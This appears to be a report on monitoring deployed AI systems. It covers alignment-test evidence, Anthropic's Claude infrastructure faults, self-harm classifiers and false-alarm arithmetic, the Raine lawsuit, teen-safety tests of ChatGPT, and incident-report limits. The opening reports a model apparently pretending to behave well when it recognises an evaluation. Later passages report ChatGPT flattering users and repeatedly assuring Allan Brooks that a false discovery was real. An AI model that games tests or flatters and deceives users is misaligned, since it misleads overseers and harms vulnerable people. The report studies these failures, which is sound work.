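A bad result on an alignment test is also stronger evidence than a good one. Suppose a deceptive model fails such a test only 40% of the time, because it often recognises the test and behaves well, and a sound model fails 2% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the model is deceptive by 20, while a pass lowers them by only about 40%. This matters for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month and described as better aligned than its predecessor. Transformer, a newsletter on AI, reported that the model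 was remarkably aware of being evaluated and might have been pretending to behave well. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

As long as OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra from the public, nobody can compare its test results with its behaviour in ordinary use, so the tests' false alarm rate remains unknown. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for withholding the model but objects that a private company should not make that decision. The GPT-4o update supports the objection, because OpenAI had the same power then and overruled its own testers.

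## Production monitoring of quality: three faults in Claude in 2025

A chatbot's answers can get worse even when nobody retrains the model. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models lowered the quality of some answers. The faults were outside the models and the written rules for their behaviour, and engineers found them only after users had complained for weeks.

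Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it through its own apps and API and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. When a message arrives, a router sends it to a server that runs the model. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and sampling software chooses one. The first fault was in the routing and the other two were in how tokens were produced, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025.

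| | Wrong servers | Corrupted output | Lost tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | The router sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones | A wrong setting sometimes gave unsuitable tokens a high probability | A compiler bug upset the search for the most likely tokens |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; probably Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 |
| Start | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
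| Fix | 4 September, reaching most platforms by 16 September | 2 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Not published | Not published |
| How Anthropic found it | Investigation prompted by complaints | Same investigation | Same investigation for Haiku 3.5; further user reports for Opus 3 |

The routing fault grew on 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers sent more short requests to the wrong servers. The share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% two days later. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon's service, the share of misrouted requests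 never passed 0.18%. Anthropic has not explained why servers built for long requests gave worse answers to short ones.

The second fault was the easiest to recognise. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code could contain an obvious syntax error. Willison (2025) quotes an early notice in which Anthropic dated the trouble with Opus 4.1 to 56.5 hours ending on 28 August, which matches the dates of this fault. Sonnet 4 had it for another five days.

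The third fault took the longest to understand. Claude's models are so large that Anthropic splits each one across many chips, which have to agree on the most probable token. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so the chips could disagree, and the most probable token was occasionally dropped. Engineers noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been masking a bug in a fast approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. For certain combinations of model and workload, that method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

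Neither a reviewer reading Claude's behaviour rules nor a tester running the model on a correctly configured server would have found anything wrong. With 0.8% of requests going to a wrong server, an outsider testing through the public API would have had a 95% chance of reaching one at least once in about 370 requests. But that server's answer would have been only slightly worse, with nothing to mark it as a fault.

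### Why the checks were slow

Before fully releasing a change to its systems, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance checks, had engineers try the change, and released it to a small group. None of this caught the faults. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and says that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an error in one step may not make the final answer wrong.

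A rough calculation shows how hard the early routing fault would have been to see in a benchmark score. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of questions correctly, and an engineer compares a run from before the fault with a separate run during it. If the two true scores are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of questions needed in each run is about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

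The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

| Requests affected | Correct answers spoiled among those affected | Drop in score | Questions needed in each run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | All | 0.64 points | 62,000 |
| 0.8% | One in ten | 0.064 points | 6.1 million |
| 16% | One in ten | 1.28 points | 16,000 |
| 16% | All | 12.8 points | 180 |

No ordinary benchmark has 62,000 questions. At the peak, a modest test might have been enough, but only if its questions had gone through the same router as users' requests at the right time. Real evaluations also have sources of noise that this calculation leaves out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that changing only the computing resources available to a coding agent moved its benchmark score by six percentage points. Anthropic's engineers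 had also noticed scores varying with the time of day, but had not measured this. Those were tests of agents, which are probably noisier than single-question tests.

The faults overlapped, and each produced different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so the complaints pointed to no single cause. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine.

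The company's privacy rules also slowed the work by limiting engineers' access to conversations, especially those users had not submitted as feedback. Engineers often could not examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce a bug.

### The remedies and a second round of faults

Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens and accepted a small loss of efficiency. It added a test for unexpected characters, built evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. The last change addresses the routing fault most directly, because a test on a separate, healthy server could not detect it.

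Within seven months, users were complaining again. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traced the new complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

- On 4 March it lowered the amount of reasoning Claude Code did by default, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. The fix came on 10 April.
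- On 16 April it told Claude to keep most final answers under 100 words. A wider set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Again, the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation at first, and neither evaluations nor staff use reproduced the problems. The API was unaffected, so an API test would have missed all three faults. The memory bug had also passed human and automated code review. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, partly because Anthropic's staff were not all using the version that customers had.

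Reviewing the changes could have caught at least one fault. When Anthropic later had Claude Opus 4.7 review the faulty code with enough of the surrounding code, it found the memory bug, though Opus 4.6 did not. Reviewing the length limit would have been less useful, because a request for short answers looks harmless until someone measures its effect. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to have more staff use the public version.

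### Privacy against diagnosis

A company that lets its engineers open any conversation will diagnose some faults faster, but it will also expose medical questions, business secrets and private confessions that users never expected engineers to read. As a compromise, Anthropic relies on conversations that users choose to send. This makes consent clear, but the sample is biased and includes nothing from users who didn't notice the fault.

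According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, in August 2025 the company kept Claude Code feedback transcripts for only 30 days because they might be sensitive. A transcript sent on 5 August would have expired at about the time the routing fix came out. Anthropic now keeps transcripts sent with the feedback command for five years, though it has not linked the change to the faults. Five years is far longer than an investigation of this kind needs, so the longer period reduces users' privacy for what is probably only a small benefit to diagnosis.

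Claude Code also prompts some users to rate a session, and stores the rating without the conversation. An engineer could use thousands of these ratings to detect that quality fell on a particular day, but would learn almost nothing about why.

A company can avoid much of this conflict when the fault is in its infrastructure. Engineers can send invented prompts to every group of servers around the clock and compare the answers without using anyone's data. Software can scan real answers for stray Thai characters without a person reading them. The conflict is harder to avoid when the fault depends on what users write, as it does for classifiers that look for people in danger.

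### User complaints as a detector

Complaints led Anthropic to the faults in both years, but how soon complaints reveal a fault depends on how many users notice and report it. Suppose a chatbot answers a million requests a day, 10,000 answers are normally bad, and users report one bad answer in a hundred. The company gets about 100 reports a day, and that number will often vary by 10 or 20 by chance. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests and visibly spoils a tenth of those adds eight reports a day, too few to stand out from the chance variation. If the fault spreads to 16% of requests, it adds 160. This resembles what happened at Anthropic, where complaints began in early August but stood out only towards the end of the month.

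The calculation also shows why complaints can reveal a change even if most users don't report problems, as long as the share who do stays fairly stable. But a fault that has always been there causes no jump in complaints, and users may welcome some faults, as many seem to have welcomed GPT-4o's flattery.

OpenAI had a more ambiguous case with Codex, its programming tool. After public complaints in autumn 2025, the company investigated even though its usage figures and its staff's experience showed no obvious problem. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), written on behalf of the Codex team, reports that the team found several small faults rather than one large one. These included older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

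User complaints are a good reason to investigate, but they are much weaker evidence about the cause. Some users complained that tasks were taking much longer, while the team's measurements showed response times improving. From individual reports, the team found that the model was retrying some tasks with longer and longer time limits, so the users were right about the delays, but slower responses were not the cause. The team also tested two months of prompt changes and the effect of web search, and ruled both out.

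Slow responses to complaints also do harm. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users of Claude Code had cancelled their subscriptions before Anthropic explained the spring faults, and that some felt "gaslit" by its earlier replies. A senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool unusable for complex engineering.

In a guide to testing AI agents, Anthropic describes user feedback as "sparse and self-selected" and skewed towards severe problems. Such feedback is much better for detecting Thai characters in an English answer than for detecting a confident, well-written answer that is wrong, because the user may never discover the error.

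### Failures that users do not mention

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how often users let a failure pass. They took 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, the public collection OpenAI also used in its replay experiments. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024 and mostly involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They excluded immediate refusals and conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit.

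Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. Three models first tagged each conversation with up to 63 signals, such as a factual error by the chatbot or frustration from the user. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a summary of those tags, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether the exchange had failed and whether the user had shown any sign of noticing.

It labelled 62,557 conversations, or 63%, as failures. In 79% of these the user gave no sign of a problem, in 12% the user reacted, and in 9% the user caught some problems and missed others. In the three most common patterns among the silent failures, the user left, the chatbot answered a different question from the one the user meant, or the chatbot confidently gave a wrong answer and the user accepted it.

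The 79% figure for silent failures should be read with caution, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message and so had no chance to object in the text. Potts and Sudhof's own totals suggest that most silent failures came from these conversations, although they argue otherwise. Users reacted at least partly in 13,189 failures. In longer conversations, they gave no sign in about half of failures, so those conversations account for at most about 13,200 of the 49,368 silent failures. The rest, nearly three-quarters, must come from conversations with one message.

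For a monitoring team, 50% is therefore the more useful figure for users who stay and talk, though it is still high. The study covers only what people wrote in the chat, so it cannot show how many would have pressed a thumbs-down button or complained elsewhere.

### Using a model as the annotator

Potts and Sudhof checked their labels by comparing those from Claude Opus 4.6 with those from GPT-5.4 on 10,000 conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance.

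| What both models read | Kappa for type of failure | Kappa for "the user simply left" |
|---|---|---|
| Only the summary of tags | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Only the conversation | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.77 | 0.59 |

The researchers chose the first method because it produced the highest agreement. But two annotators who read the same short summary will tend to agree even if the summary is wrong. When the annotators read the conversations themselves, they hardly agreed on whether a user had given up, which is the most common pattern in the results. The tags were also uncertain, with a kappa of 0.49 for factual errors. The researchers read samples of conversations while developing their categories, but they report no large set of human labels to check the models against. The high agreement therefore shows that the method is consistent, but its accuracy is unknown.

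The annotators were also much stronger than the chatbots they judged. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that a company monitoring its newest model would lack this advantage. A model that cannot detect its own mistake while answering may also fail to detect it when grading.

To find out whether the results still apply, the researchers had four newer models answer 2,000 one-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Nearly all the remaining failures were again silent, but this was almost guaranteed because no user was there to respond. The experiment is decent evidence that models have improved, but it provides almost no evidence about whether people now complain more.

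### Which obstacles are general

Others have reported difficulties like Anthropic's. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected such difficulties for NIST from three workshops and 87 papers. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, before the Claude faults, so the faults cannot have influenced what participants described.

| General obstacle in the NIST study | How it appeared at Anthropic or OpenAI |
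|---|---|
| Logs from distributed systems are hard to combine | OpenAI changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a bad session to the exact hardware |
| Teams struggle to detect a decline and to set a baseline for normal performance | Anthropic could not tell early complaints from ordinary variation |
| Correct answers for live conversations arrive late, cost a lot or do not exist | Potts and Sudhof had to rely on labels from models |
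| More detailed monitoring leaves users with less privacy | Anthropic's engineers had limited access to conversations |
| Users ignore surveys, or only unhappy ones reply | Both companies asked users to send more feedback |
| Monitoring requires money and scarce experts | OpenAI took some of its best engineers off other work |

The NIST study catalogues obstacles that practitioners and researchers reported, but it does not measure how common or expensive each one is. It is most useful for showing what remains unsettled. Participants disagreed or were unsure about who should monitor, how often, and how to combine automated and human checks. They also saw little incentive for companies to disclose incidents. Anthropic disclosed these faults in unusual detail, but it chose what to publish, and outsiders still do not know how many requests the second and third faults affected.

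Neither company has published what its investigation cost. At OpenAI, the largest cost was probably staff time. With better tools, the Codex team sorted through more than 100 reports a day. If each report took ten minutes, that would be about 17 hours of work a day, or two full-time people before anyone fixed anything. A separate group spent a week only proposing and testing possible causes, and OpenAI then set up a permanent team for this work. The engineers also removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of a program on or off for some users, because each one added another possible explanation for a bad answer. They planned to remove 80 more.

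## Production monitoring of users in danger: ChatGPT's distress and self-harm flags

Complaints can alert a company to garbled answers, but a user who is thinking about suicide usually has no complaint about the chatbot, so the company has to look for signs of danger in the conversation itself. Adam Raine's parents are suing OpenAI over how much its systems detected and what the company should have done in response.

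Matthew and Maria Raine's son died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16. He had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024, at first for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and in October their lawyers expanded the claims in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. The complaint's claims are allegations, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death.

The lawyers allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image Raine sent, and that it flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". Yet the last photograph he sent, which showed his preparations a few hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm.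 If that is right, the software scored the photograph without using the months of conversation that made its meaning clear.

According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Raine. The lawyers argue that OpenAI could have stopped conversations, pointed him to help or sent his messages to a human reviewer. They also say ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text.

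The lawyers could have produced these scores afterwards, because the parents had found the conversations on their son's devices and OpenAI offers its moderation software to outside developers. Scores produced that way would show what the software could detect, but not what anyone at OpenAI could see in April 2025. The complaint describes the flags as live records, and OpenAI's logs should show whether they were.

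The lawyers also cite OpenAI's written rules and test results. They allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced a rule to refuse conversations about self-harm with an instruction to let users "feel heard and understood", and that in February 2025 it removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content. A news alert about the amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), describes these changes as shifting the case from recklessness to intentional misconduct. OpenAI published the test results with a later model, GPT-5. GPT-4o, the model Raine used, scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single message, but 73.5% in conversations of several turns. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions".

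### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It called Raine's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts years before he first used it.

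Both sides' numbers could be correct. A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in between, and 377 flags are compatible with either account. If the numbers are accurate, the dispute is mainly about whether repeating the same advice was an adequate response to someone who kept coming back.

The case has moved slowly, and more than a year after the Raines sued, their claims were still allegations. In February 2026 a judge grouped the case with 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT and put them all on hold until a coordinating judge took over (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). The Raines had opposed the grouping and OpenAI had supported it. In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, was still approving the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

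*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 new complaints filed in two days in October. Four came from private individuals in San Francisco, whose lawyers expect the cases to join the Raine group. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe.

### Detection, escalation and action

Monitoring protects a user in danger only if three things happen in turn.

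| Step | What it requires | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software or a person recognises the danger | The software flagged 377 messages but gave the last photograph 0% |
| Escalation | The warning reaches a person, or a part of the product, that can respond | OpenAI could send messages to human reviewers but chose not to do so for self-harm |
| Action | Someone or something responds in a way that suits the danger, in time | ChatGPT carried on with every conversation |

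Monitoring can fail users at each stage, and the losses compound. Suppose a company detects 90% of users in danger, passes on 80% of those warnings in time, and responds usefully to half of the warnings passed on. It then helps 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, of the users who need it. If it publishes only its detection rate, it will appear to help far more users than it does. Detecting 99% of users in danger would raise the share helped only to about 40%.

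In August 2025, OpenAI flagged messages in which users threatened to harm others but did not refer conversations about self-harm to the police, according to Axios' *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's suicide* (2025). A decent reason for such a policy is that a police visit can frighten or endanger a person in crisis. But unless the conversation reaches a human being some other way, the outcome is the same whether it scores 5% or 95%.

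Courts have not yet decided what a company must do after it detects a danger. In a separate case over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. If that argument succeeds, companies will have an incentive to record fewer flags, because each one they record but do not act on could become evidence of what they knew. Adam's Law will partly counter this incentive by requiring a crisis protocol for children in California.

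### How many users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at about 850 million in December 2025. At that size, 0.15% is nearly 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI claimed more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so the number would be more than 1.5 million if the share had stayed the same.

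The estimate counts people rather than messages, and it includes only those who show explicit signs, so it leaves out someone who only hints. It may also include people in no danger, such as a novelist whose character is planning a suicide. OpenAI warned that because these cases are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can change the result a lot. If its method wrongly counted one safe user in 2,000, those errors would make up a third of the 0.15%.

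OpenAI's later study of replayed conversations gives rates for emotional reliance and delusional beliefs. These rates measure how often the chatbot replies badly, not how many users are at risk. A user can be in great danger even when the chatbot behaves well, so the rates can't be used to update the estimate.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations involve a user at risk, and that a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 900 of the at-risk conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

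In general, if *p* is the base rate, *s* the detection rate and *f* the share of safe conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is

*sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

| At risk per million | Detection rate | Safe conversations flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 100 | 8% |
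| 1,000 | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 100 | 47% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 0.1% | 600 | 999 | 400 | 38% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 10 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 48% |

Achieving the second row's results requires a better classifier. A company without one can set a stricter threshold on its existing classifier, which may give results like the third row's, with far fewer false alarms but four times as many people missed. Going by Raine's alleged scores, a 90% threshold would have kept only 23 of his 377 flagged messages.

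Companies like to quote accuracy, which doesn't show any of this. The Raines' lawyers cite OpenAI documentation that gives the company's moderation software an accuracy of up to 99.8% for self-harm. In the million conversations above, a program that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate. An auditor should ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, at the threshold the company actually uses.

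The same arithmetic applies to the estimate of 0.15%. If OpenAI had counted the flags from a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of safe users, it would have reported more than 1%. It must have used a much more precise method or corrected for the errors.

Looking at several messages together can help. In the example, one flag multiplies the odds that a user is at risk by 90, from 1 to 999 to about 1 to 11. A second flag, if it were independent, would raise the odds to about 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. In practice the second flag adds much less evidence, because a crime writer sets off the classifier repeatedly for the same reason. Waiting for a pattern also means doing nothing about the first disclosure, which may be the only one.

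### What false alarms cost

Reading every flag at ChatGPT's size would take thousands of reviewers. If the same classifier checked a billion users once a week, and 0.15% of them were at risk, it would raise about 11.3 million flags. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 945,000 hours, or the full working week of nearly 24,000 reviewers. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the number of reviewers to about 4,900.

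A company can put a slower, more thorough model between the classifier and the reviewers. If this second model keeps 90% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones, the 10,890 flags in the first example shrink to 1,809, of which 45% are correct. The number of people missed rises from 100 to 190. These figures hold only if the two models' errors are independent, which is doubtful when one company trained both.

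Reviewing conversations also reduces users' privacy. With the original classifier, strangers would read the conversations of almost 10 million people each week who were in no danger. Many of these people would have been writing about a bereavement, a patient or a character in a story. Once users know that strangers may read their conversations, some people in real danger will stop confiding in the chatbot. A few of them may lose nothing if they talk to a person instead, but others may talk to nobody.

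The harm done by an unnecessary intervention depends on the type of intervention. A helpline number in a reply takes a few seconds to read, but users who see one too often may learn to ignore it, even when they need it. A call to a parent can reveal a secret that a teenager had good reason to keep, and a police visit can do lasting harm. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for showing a helpline, a higher one for human review and the highest for contacting a third party.

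Even a correct alarm can lead to a harmful action. In a recent test of ChatGPT, one simulated teenager, Amara, was suicidal and lived with an abusive father. She warned that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The standard alert to a parent would be the wrong response in her case, even if a classifier identified the danger perfectly.

### Testing ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Amara was one of four characters in *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment that the child-safety group Common Sense Media published in October 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI had launched a set of protections, also called ChatGPT for Teens, for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive an alert when OpenAI's systems detect a high-risk situation. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after, and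 rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for children.

Only part of this work tested the alerts.

| Test | Accounts | What the testers sent | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | One linked account, registered to a 13-year-old | 990 prompts over several weeks; psychiatrists had judged that 541 called for a crisis resource | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure |
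| After the launch | Another linked account, registered to a 13-year-old | 450 prompts, of which 251 called for a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
| Search for the trigger point | More than a dozen new linked accounts | Conversations of up to an hour, all with explicit disclosures | None |

The widely quoted figure of two alerts across 450 prompts therefore describes one account after the launch. Some news reports say that two of four parent accounts received no warning. Common Sense Media's report does not give that count. It has four alerts in total and four characters, so the two-of-four figure may be a misreading or come from a different test.

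Two alerts for 450 prompts does not amount to a detection rate of 0.4%, because many of the prompts did not call for help and nobody would want a separate alert for each of the 251 that did. For that account, the system sent one alert about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, which were the two relevant topics. But it failed to repeat either alert as the disclosures continued, and neither alert showed the parent when the conversation had taken place.

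The results from the new accounts are more worrying because no parent received an alert. The testers opened these accounts with no history, linked them to a parent, and played the four characters for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. Two characters had eating disorders, one self-harmed and Amara was suicidal. Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of what a teenager says, so a first disclosure may not trigger an alert, however explicit it is.

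OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before the controls had fully launched, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). The objection is fair for eating disorders, because those alerts began only on 10 September, but weak for suicide and self-harm, which the alerts already covered before the teen launch.

The company also told Common Sense Media that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours, and it added this to its help pages only afterwards. It said the delay comes from checking that the adult is the parent, and that it has committed to sending alerts within an hour once the accounts are linked. The testers checked and found that some of their accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, and they stood by their conclusion.

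Only the accounts linked for longer are good evidence, and their number is not public. If there were six, a system that alerted parents 39% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of sending no alerts for any of them. Such a system would be poor, but much better than one that never responds to a first disclosure.

It is also uncertain whether account history explains the alerts. The new accounts were free and the accounts that produced alerts were paid, so they differed in more than their history. One later alert dates from 28 August, only three days after that round of testing began, which leaves little time for the weeks of history that the group describes. A better test would send the same disclosure from old and new accounts of the same type, all linked for at least a day.

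Common Sense Media is only partly independent of OpenAI. The two had jointly backed a ballot measure on chatbot safety, and the group's *Youth AI Safety Institute* takes money from both philanthropy and industry, according to the group's page on the institute. Any bias this created did not make the report lenient.

### What ChatGPT told the teenagers

An alert to a parent is one possible action, but the most common is the reply itself. The testers sent the same mental-health prompts before and after the launch, including 201 that psychiatrists had decided in advance called for a crisis resource.

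| Share of the 201 replies that | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Offered any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

For suicide and self-harm, the share of responses with a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. The testers cannot tell whether the new protections caused the decline, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September. The clinical reviewers judged much of the later advice sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to give methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food.

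ChatGPT also included crisis resources in 27 of its replies to 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, a condition that rarely involves a crisis. The experts had judged that none of these prompts called for them. Yet ChatGPT missed about a quarter of the cases where a resource was warranted. Moving a single threshold up or down would fix one of these errors and worsen the other.

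Other behaviour weakened the later steps. After describing hearing voices and not sleeping for three days, a tester claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget everything. ChatGPT removed the disclosures from its memory but still recommended talking to an adult. In another conversation about psychosis, it interrupted to ask which of two responses the user preferred. A person losing touch with reality is a particularly poor judge of which reply is better, and OpenAI had learned in April 2025 that such preferences can badly mislead it.

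A teenager who signs up as an adult may get none of these protections. OpenAI says it can estimate age from how someone uses ChatGPT. The testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, discussing school, puberty and being 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts never switched to the teen version.

Common Sense Media compares ChatGPT unfavourably with mental-health apps designed for teenagers, where a similar disclosure led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. The comparison shows that fast escalation is possible, but those apps have an easier task because a far larger share of their users is likely to be in distress. The last row of the earlier table shows that when 10,000 users per million are at risk instead of 1,000, nearly half of the same classifier's flags are correct, which makes a phone call after every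 flag much easier to justify.

### Why public incident reports cannot give a rate

People without access to OpenAI's logs can count the cases that become public. Mengesha and colleagues explain why such counts do not reveal how dangerous a chatbot is. The number of reports depends on three things at once:

reports = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that a harm becomes a report.

Exposure here means the number of opportunities for harm, such as conversations with suicidal users. If reports double, the chatbot may have become more dangerous, more people may be using it, or journalists may have become more interested, and the count alone is not enough to tell which.

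Many harms never reach a public database. Someone has to notice the harm, attribute it to an AI system, keep a record and disclose it. Whoever maintains the database then has to find the report and accept it as relevant. If half of all cases were lost at each of these six stages, fewer than 2% would remain. Raine's conversations became public because his parents searched his devices. Another family might never look, or might find the conversations and tell nobody. Databases built from news reports also over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harm that builds slowly.

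Mengesha and colleagues test their method on conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them. In the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news articles, they found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The number of harms in those entries rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that summarised large groups of people or chatbots, one of them based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal users. A similar collection run by the OECD had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

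They then estimated exposure and harm separately from company figures, surveys and web traffic.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share that went badly | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

On these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm grew. After accounting for uncertainty in its inputs, the model gave a 59% probability to this combination of rising exposure and falling risk, and a 10% probability to both rising. It could not classify the trend in the remaining 32%.

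Outsiders have little data for making these estimates. The researchers applied OpenAI's 0.15% to every major chatbot and to both years, so the tripling of exposure reflects only growth in the number of users. The fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from OpenAI's grading of its own models on deliberately challenging conversations. If that grading was too generous to newer models, the improvement is overstated, and no number of news reports would reveal it.

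Mengesha and colleagues conclude that harm this private should be studied through surveys and data from the companies themselves. OpenAI's estimate may be flawed, but they could use it in their calculations. As of May 2026, Google had published no comparable figure for Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot.

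## Forensic analysis of one long conversation: the Allan Brooks transcript

Someone has to read a particular conversation to learn how it went wrong, because estimates of how many users are at risk do not explain this. In 2025 Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from near Toronto, gave his ChatGPT transcript to the New York Times and to Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI for four years.

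On 6 May 2025, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), Brooks was at home with his eight-year-old son when he asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi in simple terms. Over the next three weeks he came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. The exchange lasted 300 hours over 21 days, according to the Times's account, carried by DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

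Brooks had no history of mental illness, and he kept checking whether his discovery was real. In a case summary for a psychiatry podcast, Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues report that ChatGPT assured him more than 50 times that it was. Wilkins recounts in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs of ChatGPT* that Brooks went without food and sleep and emailed safety officials across North America. When he began to have doubts, Google's Gemini helped him see that the discovery was false. He has since sued OpenAI.

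### What Adler found

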